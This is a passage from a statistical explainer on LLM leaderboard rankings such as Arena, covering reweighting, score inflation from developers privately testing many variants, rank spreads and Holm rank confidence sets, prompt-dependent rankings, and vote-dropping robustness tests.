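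Arena states in its April 2026 rules that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. With enough votes, this is true if the target is the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best when every pair counts equally. But the method requires every pair to have some chance of being matched in a battle. Arena retires older models from battles, so many of them never face the newer ones. The 427 models in the November table form 90,951 possible pairs, and reweighting can't supply results for pairs that were never matched. For those pairs, the scores still depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

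The weights also correct for which models were compared, but not for when they were compared. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Model D beat B only 10% of the time on the first task but 80% on the second. Retiring D halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping it in. The simulation used extreme win rates, so it shows that such an error is possible but not how large it is on Arena. Arena's prompts have changed considerably, though, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

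Reweighting also reduces precision, because a few votes on rare pairs receive large weights. If the example had 1,200 votes, they would give about as much precision as 430 equally weighted ones. Sargent and colleagues recover some of the lost precision using predictions from AI judges.

Counting all pairs equally is not the only reasonable target. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a score by taking the log-odds of each pair and using least squares to fit strengths whose differences are closest to those log-odds. This score also has a clear meaning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, and in the example it puts B ahead by 14 points instead of 12. Someone choosing among the top five models might prefer a target that covers only the ten pairs among them, since most of the 90,951 pairs involve models they would never consider.

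### Picking the best of several scores

A confidence interval for one model's score assumes that nobody selected the score for being high. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model on Arena and releases the one with the best score. Each score contains some random error, and the variant with the best score was probably lucky. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard errors on average.

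For a model evenly matched with its opponents, Singh and colleagues put the standard error at 347.4/√n Arena points after *n* votes. It is 11.0 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current rules, and 6.3 after 3,000. The following table shows the average inflation, along with how often the winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true score:

| Equal variants tested | Inflation, 1,000 votes each | Inflation, 3,000 votes each | Intervals containing the true score |
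|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 points | 3.6 points | 95% |
| 10 | 16.9 points | 9.8 points | 78% |
| 27 | 22.0 points | 12.7 points | 50% |
| 50 | 24.7 points | 14.3 points | 28% |

If a developer tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, the expected inflation in the score is larger than the seven-point gap between first and second place in November 2026. The published margin would still be about ±12 points, the same as for a model that the developer tested once.

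Variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the best score also tends to find a better model. Singh and colleagues calculate a "bias" of about 56 points for 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but their formula uses an upper bound, √(2 ln N), instead of the average. The winner's average advantage over a typical variant is about 47 points, of which about 43 come from real differences between the variants and about four from luck. The 43 points don't make the winner's score wrong, though they are unfair if some developers can test more variants than others.

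In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that developers privately tested many variants on Arena. They identified unreleased models by prompting them to identify themselves, and counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify themselves. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

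Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the platform they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 (+21/−22) and 1,069 (+19/−23), with four other models between them. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that a developer can gain from multiple submissions, even of the same model.

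LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It gave the scores as 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (±18/22), pointed out that the intervals overlap, and called the difference ordinary statistical noise. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant, but a direct calculation supports LMArena here. With Singh and colleagues' figures, the difference is 17 points and its 95% margin of error is about 30. With errors of this size, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average.

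This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' argument, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting noise. Someone who saw only the score of 1,069 couldn't know about the 1,052. But one pair of copies is too little data to estimate the size of the gain well. Theory gives a better estimate of about six points for two copies with this much error.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. This 38-point gap is slightly larger than the 95% margin of error on the difference, about 34 points. It probably reflects some real difference in how much Arena's voters liked the two variants, so it can't be used to measure inflation.

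The two sides also disagree about the likely size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two different results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose spread was chosen arbitrarily. The objection is sound, since the gain depends almost entirely on that spread. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is somewhat below the 14.3 in the table, and ties could explain part of the difference because they make results less variable.

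Singh and colleagues show that private testing happened on a large scale and that selecting the best score inflates it, but they don't establish how much any real model gained because they never saw the scores of other developers' private variants. LMArena shows that luck adds about ten points, not a hundred. But ten points can decide first place, which makes its description of the gains as "minimal" harder to accept.

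LMArena also argued that the inflation fades as new votes arrive after release. The earlier selection doesn't affect new votes, so if the platform pools them with the old ones, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. At the time, LMArena published a pre-tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. With that many votes, the score of the best of ten equally strong variants would be inflated by 12 points on average. Adding 2,000 new votes would reduce the inflation to six points, and adding 10,000 instead would reduce it to two. If the platform discarded the old votes, the inflation would disappear at once, but the confidence interval would be wider.

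In its reply, LMArena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's April 2026 rules are stricter in one respect, because they apply to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release. Such a model's score stays "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive. Arena doesn't specify how many are enough, or whether votes from before the release still count. Readers can tell from the label that a score may be too high, but to work out by how much, they would need to know how many variants the developer tested and what votes each received.

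Readers make a similar selection when they look only at the top row of a table. If several models are about equally good, the one in first place probably had some luck, even if no developer tested anything privately.

### Other users and other prompts

An overall score depends on the mix of topics, as the Python and film prompts showed, and a different mix can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A leads model B by 30 points on programming and trails by 20 on writing. If 60% of the prompts are about programming and the rest are about writing, A leads overall by 10 points. For a company whose prompts are 20% programming and 80% writing, B leads by 10. A million more votes would make the interval around A's overall lead very narrow, but that lead would be no more relevant to the company.

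Singh and colleagues describe several ways Arena's prompts may differ from those in other uses. The platform limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and its users are disproportionately software developers. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's data can partly predict the next month's questions.

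To test whether this helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They then measured each copy's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena with an AI judge, and its accuracy on MMLU:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
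| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes isn't representative of its platform. That is a fair reason not to treat the gain as a forecast of Arena scores. But the experiment does show that a model can become much better at Arena-style prompts without improving on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU can't show whether the gains would carry over to other kinds of conversation.

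Readers may also value different things in an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, excluding ties, that compared 116 models. They added measures of formatting, length and language to the Bradley–Terry model, so that each model's score describes the preference left after accounting for presentation. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's use of bold text, relative to the other answer, was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, or about 18 Arena points. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds, or about 27 points.

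After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The adjusted ranking may not measure ability any better. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that it does when they compared it with outside tests, and a longer or better-organized answer may really be more useful. They recommend publishing both rankings. The original may suit a company that shows answers directly to customers, but a company that feeds answers into other software has little reason to reward bold text.

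A leaderboard for one subject can match a reader's own use more closely than the overall table, but it has fewer votes, so its scores are less certain. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

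## Confidence intervals for ranks

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own. If a model scores 1,500 ± 5 and its nearest rivals are at 1,470 and 1,530, its rank is clear. But if twenty rivals score between 1,495 and 1,505, the same interval is compatible with almost any place among them. Ranks also change in whole steps, when one model's score passes another's, while scores can change gradually. The bell-curve formulas for scores therefore don't apply to ranks, and Arena has used two different rules to derive ranks from score intervals.

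### Arena's older rule

The platform used to rank each model by counting the models whose score intervals lay wholly above that model's interval and adding one, so models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* reproduces the table from June 25, 2025, in which the first six models have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The sixth model scored 1,422, and its interval ended at 1,426. The third model's interval began at 1,425, so the two overlapped by one point and shared third place.

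This number is the best rank a model could have, so the rule favored models with few votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, lists two models with 1,494 points on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had 61,238 votes and a margin of ±4, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had 5,125 votes and a margin of ±9. The older rule would have put Gemini in a tie for first and Opus third, only because Gemini's score was less certain.

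In its 2024 paper, LMSYS guaranteed that, with 95% probability, the rule ranks no model worse than its true rank. This guarantee requires score intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true scores at once. LMSYS called this correction to the intervals "technically required" for ranking, but also reported ordinary intervals because the corrected ones were so conservative. With 50 models, each corrected interval extends 8.1 standard errors on either side of the score, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. Arena's tables use ordinary intervals, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

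### The rank spread

Arena later replaced the shared ranks with two pieces of information. Each model now has a unique "raw rank", which is its place in the order of scores, and a "rank spread" from its best to its worst possible rank:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

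The best rank is the same number as under the older rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends are above the model's lower end. Arena's published formula for the worst rank omits the word "other". Taken literally, it would make every worst rank one place too low, because a model's upper end is always above its own lower end. Arena's explanation in words makes clear that it compares each model only with the others. The column was in place by March 2026, when Arena described it on a help page. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no change to the rule between late April and October 26, 2026.

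Suppose a leaderboard has three models with these score intervals:

| Model | Score interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 12 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 8 to 11 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 to 9 | 2 | 3 |

A can fall to second place because C's interval extends above 10. B can rise to second because only A's interval lies wholly above B's. A and B can therefore both rank second, and according to Arena's announcement of the new method, two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. But A and B are not tied in any useful sense, since every score in A's interval is higher than every score in B's. The intervals allow three orders (A, C, B; C, A, B; and A, B, C). A is second only if C is first, B is second only if C is third, and A is ahead of B in all three orders.

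If two models' rank spreads have no rank in common, their score intervals don't overlap. Models with overlapping score intervals could swap places, so their spreads would share at least two ranks.

The same thing happens with real votes. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculated rank spreads for 45 models from Arena's public dataset of about 140,000 votes. OpenAI's o3 had a score interval of 1,076 to 1,089 and a rank spread of 2 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a score interval of 1,058 to 1,070 and a rank spread of 4 to 8. Both spreads include ranks 4 to 7, so the models would be tied according to Arena's statement. Yet o3 led by 18.9 points, or about 4.2 standard errors of the difference, which is very strong evidence that voters preferred it.

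Spreads become very wide when votes are scarce. In the October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the leader's spread ran from 1 to 29. The top five models had 27 possible ranks each on average, according to Sargent and colleagues. A worst rank of 29 means that 28 other models had intervals reaching above the lower end of the leader's. It doesn't mean that 29th place was likely, since the leader would be there only if all 28 were really better. A spread gives no probabilities for the ranks inside it. Some of the 28 could even be significantly worse than the leader, because intervals can overlap when the difference between two scores is significant.

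### Overlap and tests of the difference

Suppose two models' scores have independent errors with the same standard error, *s*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*s* to either side, so the intervals separate once the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92*s*. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*, so separate intervals require a gap of 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while an ordinary test at the 5% level requires only 1.96. Two equally good models would show a gap of at least 2.77 standard errors about 0.6% of the time.

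If both models have margins of ±5 points, a lead of 7.1 points is significant, but the intervals overlap until the lead reaches 10. (Two scores from the same Bradley–Terry fit are not fully independent. An exact test subtracts twice their covariance, which the sandwich formula also supplies, from the sum of their variances.)

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes. The margin of error on the difference is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points, so the two-point lead has a 95% interval from −4.4 to 8.4. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large 54% of the time. Both models would need about ten times as many votes for a two-point lead to be statistically significant.

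The following table compares Claude Fable 5 with some of the models below it, treating the errors as independent:

| Model | Score | Fable 5's lead | Lead needed for a significant test | Lead needed for separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 ± 4 | 2 | 6.4 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,504 ± 11 | 3 | 12.1 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,502 ± 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 9 |
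| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,499 ± 10 | 8 | 11.2 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 ± 3 | 9 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,494 ± 9 | 13 | 10.3 | 14 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is significantly behind the leader in a pairwise test, but their confidence intervals overlap, so it still counts toward the leader's worst rank, which is at least 6.

For a single pair of models, checking whether their intervals overlap is a stricter test than the usual one, but neither test accounts for the many pairs on a leaderboard. If 15 models were all equally good and equally well measured, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of their 105 pairs of intervals did not overlap. The 427 models in Arena's November table form 90,951 pairs.

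### Rank confidence sets

A rank confidence set contains a model's true rank with a stated probability. In their study of MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini build these sets from tests of the differences between models. With rank 1 as the best, the procedure for one model, J, on a leaderboard of M models is:

1. Run two one-sided tests against every other model. One looks for evidence that the other model is better than J, and the other for evidence that it is worse.
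2. Correct the results for the number of tests.
3. Set J's best rank to 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better.
4. Set J's worst rank to M minus the number of models that are significantly worse.

If four models really are better than J, J can't rank higher than fifth. The set can therefore miss J's true rank only if at least one significant result is wrong, so the correction in step 2 has to keep the chance of any such error below 5%.

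The method uses Holm's 1979 correction, which keeps the chance of even one false positive among K tests at or below α. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and only the results before it count as significant. This guarantee holds however the tests are related, which matters here because all of J's tests use J's score.

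In the three-model example, A leads B by 3 points, which is 4.2 standard errors of the difference. A leads C by 1.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and C leads B by the same amount. Only the difference between A and B is significant after the correction. A's rank set is therefore 1 to 2, C's is 1 to 3 and B's is 2 to 3, the same as the rank spreads. Valid rank sets can overlap even when one model is clearly better than another, so a reader comparing two models should look at the test for that pair.

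**Marginal and simultaneous coverage.** A set with *marginal* coverage has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one model named in advance. Holm's correction then has to cover only that model's tests, with a 2.5% error rate for each direction. Sets with *simultaneous* coverage have a 95% chance of all containing their models' true ranks, so the correction must cover all M(M − 1) tests on the leaderboard. A developer checking its own model can use a marginal set. Someone asking about whichever model came first needs a simultaneous one, because the votes that put that model first also determine its set.

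The gap required under each standard, measured in standard errors of the difference, is:

| Standard | 45 models | 427 models |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one pair at 5% | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Separate score intervals, equal errors | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Marginal rank set, first Holm step | 3.25 | 3.85 |
| Simultaneous rank sets, first Holm step | 4.05 | 5.01 |

For two models measured as precisely as the September leaders, 3.85 standard errors is about 13 points and 5.01 is about 16. These are the strictest thresholds, since Holm's later steps require smaller differences.

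For a marginal set, the first Holm step also requires 2.77 standard errors when there are ten models. Arena's rule is therefore stricter than necessary on smaller leaderboards, where its spreads tend to be too wide, and can be too lenient on larger ones. This helps explain why statisticians have criticized ranks derived from separate score intervals for both faults. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) notes that such sets can be either too conservative or too narrow, depending on the true scores.

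The difference can be small in practice. Neuhof and Benjamini compared rank spreads with marginal Holm sets for the same 45 models. The two were identical for 23 models, including all of the top ten. The Holm set was wider for 21 models, usually by one to three ranks. The largest change was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range widened from 27–32 to 25–35.

Holm's procedure narrowed the rank set of only the last-place model, Magistral Medium, from 43–45 to 44–45. Almost all the other models were so far ahead of it that only two tests were left when the procedure reached Mistral Small 3.1, so the threshold had risen from 0.06% to 1.25%. Mistral Small's lead of about 2.4 standard errors was enough to pass, although the two models' score intervals overlapped.

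A seemingly simpler method is the bootstrap, which redraws the votes many times, ranks the models each time and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks. It can fail badly when models are equally good. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated leaderboards of 10 and 30 models and made some of the true scores equal. A tied model's true rank is the whole range of places it shares with the others, and an interval is correct only if it contains that range. With ties, the bootstrap intervals were correct 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the Holm sets. The intended rates were 90% to 98%. Without ties, the bootstrap reached 98%.

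The failure arises because redraws start from the observed data and so reproduce its chance errors. If ten models are equally good, the one that scores highest by chance will also rank near the top in most redraws, so its interval will leave out the lower places. Requiring an interval to include every tied place is a demanding standard, and exact ties are rare, but the top of a leaderboard often contains models whose true differences are tiny compared with the error.

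Holm's correction is cautious because it allows for any relationship between the tests. Sargent and colleagues instead use the correlations between the score differences, which arise because all the differences come from one set of scores. For example, if model A's score is too high, all of A's leads are too large. They simulate errors with the estimated variances and covariances and record the largest standardized error among all pairs in each simulation. The 95th percentile of these maximums is the threshold for every pair. The resulting confidence sets have simultaneous coverage in large samples, and they narrow the sets further with predictions from AI judges.

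These sets also allow statements about groups. A model is certainly in the top *k*, at the stated confidence level, if its worst rank is *k* or better. In the 45-model comparison, the first eight models all had a worst rank of 8 or better, and no other model had a best rank above 9. The data thus separate the top eight from the rest, while leaving the order from second to eighth place uncertain. (Those Holm sets were marginal, so the statement about all eight together would need simultaneous sets to have a 95% guarantee.)

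**Indifference margins.** With enough votes, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. An analyst can instead test whether the difference exceeds a margin δ, the smallest lead that would matter in practice. In September, Claude Fable 5 led the tenth model, Muse Spark 1.1, by 15 points with a standard error of 3.6. The lead is 4.2 standard errors above zero, so it is almost certainly real. If δ is ten points (a win rate of 51.4%), the lead exceeds it by five points, or 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant.

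Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing the margin in advance, based on knowledge of the application. They used two percentage points on MMLU. An analyst who derives the margin from the scores should do so on a separate part of the data, or the stated error rate will no longer hold.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues replace the single ranking with a different one for each kind of prompt. In their extended Bradley–Terry model, published in March 2026, the strength of model *i* on a prompt with measured features *x* is

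θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + xᵀβᵢ

The first term is the model's baseline strength, and βᵢ gives how much each feature raises or lowers it. For a chosen *x*, the procedure compares the models' strengths pair by pair and counts the significant differences, as before. The significance threshold comes from simulating the largest error among the relevant pairs.

Their first dataset has about 55,000 Arena votes, from which they selected five models. The only feature is the length of the prompt in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The table gives simultaneous 95% rank sets for some of the lengths:

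| Prompt length | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 87 tokens | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 240 to 350 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 470 to 973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

The order of the five models is almost completely clear for short prompts, but the data don't rule out any order for long ones. The method fits a straight line to each model's strength as prompt length increases, so the ranking for very long prompts depends almost entirely on the slopes of those lines, and no two slopes differ significantly. This lack of evidence doesn't imply that the models handle long prompts equally well.

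The second analysis uses the dataset of about 140,000 votes, ten models and ten tags that describe a prompt, such as "Code", "Creativity" or "Specificity" (a precise request). A prompt can have several tags. Each cell below gives a model's estimated rank for prompts with only one tag, followed by its marginal 95% set:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
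| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Qwen-Max's sets for "Code" and "Specificity" have no rank in common, which is good evidence that its position depends on the type of prompt. Most other changes in rank are within the margin of error. Across all ten tags, only "Specificity" had a clear winner, Grok-4. Even that result should be read with some caution, because the analysis produced 100 marginal sets. If each had exactly a 5% chance of being wrong, about five would be wrong, and readers tend to notice the most striking ones.

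Rankings differ more across combinations of tags than across single tags. For complex coding prompts with six tags, Qwen-Max's set is 1–3 and Grok-4's contains only last place. For creative prompts, Grok-4's set contains only first place and Qwen-Max's is 4–10. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the effects of tags are additive, because the model has no terms for interactions between tags. Grok-4 was fifth for "Code" alone, but its ninth places for "Problem Solving" and "Real World" lower its combined rank.

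Avelar Menendez and colleagues also left out ties and treated the turns of a conversation as independent comparisons. One person usually judges all the turns, so their confidence sets are probably somewhat too narrow, for the same reason that intervals are too narrow when they ignore repeat voters.

### Rank intervals across tasks

For leaderboards that combine many tests, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (June 2026) gives a hierarchical method for predicting where a model will rank on a task that is not in the collection. Neuhof and Benjamini first construct a Holm set for every model on every task. For each model, they then sort the best ranks from all N tasks, sort the worst ranks separately, and cut off the extremes of both lists.

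The cutoffs come from conformal prediction, a method that uses only the order of the data. If the new task comes from the same population as the N old ones, its result is equally likely to fall at any position among all N + 1. For a second stage that may fail with probability α, and with rank 1 as the best, the interval starts at the best rank in position (N + 1)α/2, rounded down, and ends at the worst rank in position (N + 1)(1 − α/2), rounded up. The final interval misses the true rank on the new task with probability at most α plus the 5% error rate of the first-stage sets.

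Neuhof and Benjamini first applied the method to TabArena, a leaderboard of 44 machine-learning models for data in tables, such as customer records. Each of its 51 datasets counted as one task. They set α to 50%, so each interval runs from the 13th entry in the sorted list of best ranks to the 39th entry in the sorted list of worst ranks, and the guarantee is only 45%. A 90% guarantee would require an α of 5%, and the formula would select the most extreme ranks from all 51 datasets. For a model whose results vary between datasets, that interval could include most of the leaderboard.

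The guaranteed coverage is a minimum, and coverage in simulations was much higher. With α at 50% and no ties between models, the intervals contained the true rank on a new task between 73% and 99% of the time. This supports the intervals' validity, but readers can infer little from the stated level about how often an interval will be right.

On TabArena, one version of the nearest-neighbor method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had a higher overall Elo score than five other models. But all versions of that method had rank intervals at the bottom, because they consistently ranked among the worst on individual datasets. Two of the leading models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets, whereas RealMLP's was precise on some and very uncertain on others. On an airline customer satisfaction dataset,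 RealMLP's set of ranks had a width of one and CatBoost's had a width of six. Someone choosing between them would need the results for datasets similar to their own.

The second application used the MMLU data on 15 language models. Neuhof and Benjamini set aside ten of the 57 subjects at random and built intervals from the other 47. For every model, the intervals contained the rank sets of at least 45% of the held-out subjects, as intended. This is a weak check because only ten subjects were held out. Some of the intervals' width comes from subjects such as abstract algebra, which, like virology, barely separated the models.

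These intervals behave differently from confidence intervals for an average rank or score. Adding questions to each subject narrows the subject-level sets, but adding subjects doesn't necessarily narrow the final interval, because a model's true rank varies between subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini did not combine Arena's prompt categories in this way because the method needs separate tasks, and one prompt can belong to several categories.

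## How to test whether a few votes decide a ranking

Confidence intervals for scores and ranks describe how a table might change if different people had cast the votes. Huang and colleagues instead look for a small set of existing votes whose removal would change the ranking. In the example of 520 votes for Red and 480 for Blue, the smallest such set is 41 of Red's votes, and removing them puts Blue ahead by 480 to 479. With dozens of models, nobody can find the smallest set by counting, because removing one vote slightly changes every model's score. The vote-dropping test estimates each vote's effect with a formula, removes the votes with the largest effects and recalculates the ranking.

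### Robustness to dropped votes

The top *k* models are *robust at level α* if removing at most a fraction α of the votes cannot change which models are in the top *k*. On a leaderboard with 57,000 votes, α = 0.1% allows up to 57 removals. The order within the top *k* doesn't count, so the top five can be robust even if removing a single vote would swap second and third place. For *k* = 1, robustness means that the leader stays first.

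This is a worst-case definition. Removing votes at random changes a ranking much less, because it deletes about the same share of the votes for and against each model. Huang and colleagues defend using the worst case because the tasks behind a ranking are rarely a perfect random sample of the tasks people will bring later. A reader might accept an imperfect sample if small departures from random sampling had small effects, but not if a tiny share of the votes decided which model came first. One can object that future users are unlikely to differ from past voters in exactly the way that would change the ranking most. A ranking that fails the test could change with a slightly different group of voters, but the test doesn't give the probability that it would.

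Robustness is also different from statistical significance. Suppose two models have met N times and the lead is just large enough to be significant at the 5% level. Reversing it takes about 1.96√N removals:

| Votes between the two models | Smallest significant lead | Removals needed | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.6 points | about 62 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.8 points | about 196 | 2.0% |
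| 100,000 | 2.2 points | about 620 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 points | about 1,960 | 0.2% |

A larger sample can make a small lead statistically significant, but it doesn't make that lead more robust. If Red has 52% of the votes, reversing the order requires dropping about 4% of them, whether the two models have met a thousand times or a million. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020), which introduced the method behind the vote-dropping test, shows more generally that sensitivity to dropped data depends mainly on the size of an effect relative to the noise. This sensitivity doesn't vanish as the data grow, even when the statistical model is exactly right.

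Researchers who use this method often count the removal of up to 1% of the data as "small". That threshold makes little sense for a leaderboard with hundreds of models, because α is a fraction of all votes and any one model appears in few of them. One percent of Arena's 9.2 million votes is about 92,000, more than 20 times the 4,273 votes that a recent leader had. The number of removals is easier to interpret when compared with the number of votes that the two competing models received.

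### Too many sets to check

The direct way to check robustness is to remove every possible set of votes and refit the Bradley–Terry model each time, but there are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Many of these sets are interchangeable, because the fit uses only the models' names and the outcome of each vote. Even if there were just 1,000 distinct kinds of vote, though, about 10^95 sets would remain. In a much smaller example from Broderick and colleagues, there are over a billion ways to remove 4 observations out of 400, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take more than 33 years.

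Their shortcut gives every observation a weight, where 1 keeps the observation and 0 removes it. The result changes smoothly as a weight moves between these values, so calculus gives the rate at which the result responds to each weight, called the observation's *influence score*. The method assumes that this rate stays the same from 1 to 0 and that the effects of several removals add up. Under these assumptions, the worst set of a given size to remove is the observations with the largest effects in the unwanted direction, and finding it takes one analysis and a sort.

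Broderick and colleagues tried this on a study of small loans to about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect of the loans on business profit was −$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. According to the influence scores, removing one particular household would raise the estimate by $4.95. When they reran the analysis without it, the estimate was +$0.40, as predicted. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but removing 15 households produced a significant gain of $7.03. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) extended the method to rankings of statistical results in cell biology.

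### The influence of one vote

For the Bradley–Terry model, the influence score follows from a property of the fitted strengths. In the notation of the sandwich formula, xₜ marks the two models in vote *t* with +1 and −1, yₜ is the result and pₜ is the predicted chance that the first model wins. At the fitted strengths, the weighted prediction errors cancel:

Σ wₜ xₜ (yₜ − pₜ) = 0

In the original data, every weight wₜ is 1. Now raise the weight of one vote by a small amount ε. This adds ε xₜ(yₜ − pₜ) to the sum, and the strengths have to move to bring the sum back to zero. If they move by a list of changes Δ, the prediction for each vote *s* rises by pₛ(1 − pₛ) xₛᵀΔ, which lowers the sum by XᵀVXΔ. Here X is the matrix whose rows are the lists xₛ, and V has the values pₛ(1 − pₛ) on its diagonal. The two changes have to balance:

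XᵀVX Δ = ε xₜ (yₜ − pₜ)

Solving for Δ and dividing by ε gives the influence of vote *t* on all the strengths:

∂θ̂/∂wₜ = (XᵀVX)⁻¹ xₜ (yₜ − pₜ)

The matrix XᵀVX is the curvature H from the sandwich formula. A vote's influence score for the gap between models A and B is A's entry in this list minus B's. Removing the vote lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the gap changes by approximately the negative of the score.

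The same scores also give the standard error. The sum of all votes' squared scores for a gap is the sandwich variance of that gap, and its square root is the standard error. A confidence interval therefore depends on the scores of all votes, while the vote-dropping test uses only the largest scores on one side.

For Red and Blue, H is 249.6 and the residual of a Red win is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. Removing one Red win should lower Red's lead by 0.48/249.6 = 0.00192, or 0.33 Arena points. At that rate, erasing Red's 13.9-point lead takes 42 removals. The exact number is 41, because each removal makes the remaining votes count slightly more.

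### Why upsets matter most

The last factor in the formula, yₜ − pₜ, is the residual, the difference between the result and the prediction. It is largest when the result is a surprise:

| Predicted chance that A wins | A wins | Tie | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

If model A loses a match in which its predicted chance of losing was 10%, the residual is 0.9 in size, compared with 0.5 for a loss in an even match. Other things being equal, removing that loss moves A's score 1.8 times as far as removing the even-match loss, and nine times as far as removing a loss with a predicted probability of 90%.

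Suppose models A and B have never faced each other, but each has faced a much weaker model C 100 times. A won 90 of its battles and B won 89, so A leads B by 18.5 Arena points. Putting B first by removing A's wins over C takes ten removals, because those wins were expected and each removal lowers A's score by only about 1.9 points. Removing just two of B's losses to C has the same effect, because those losses were upsets and removing one raises B's score by about 16 points.

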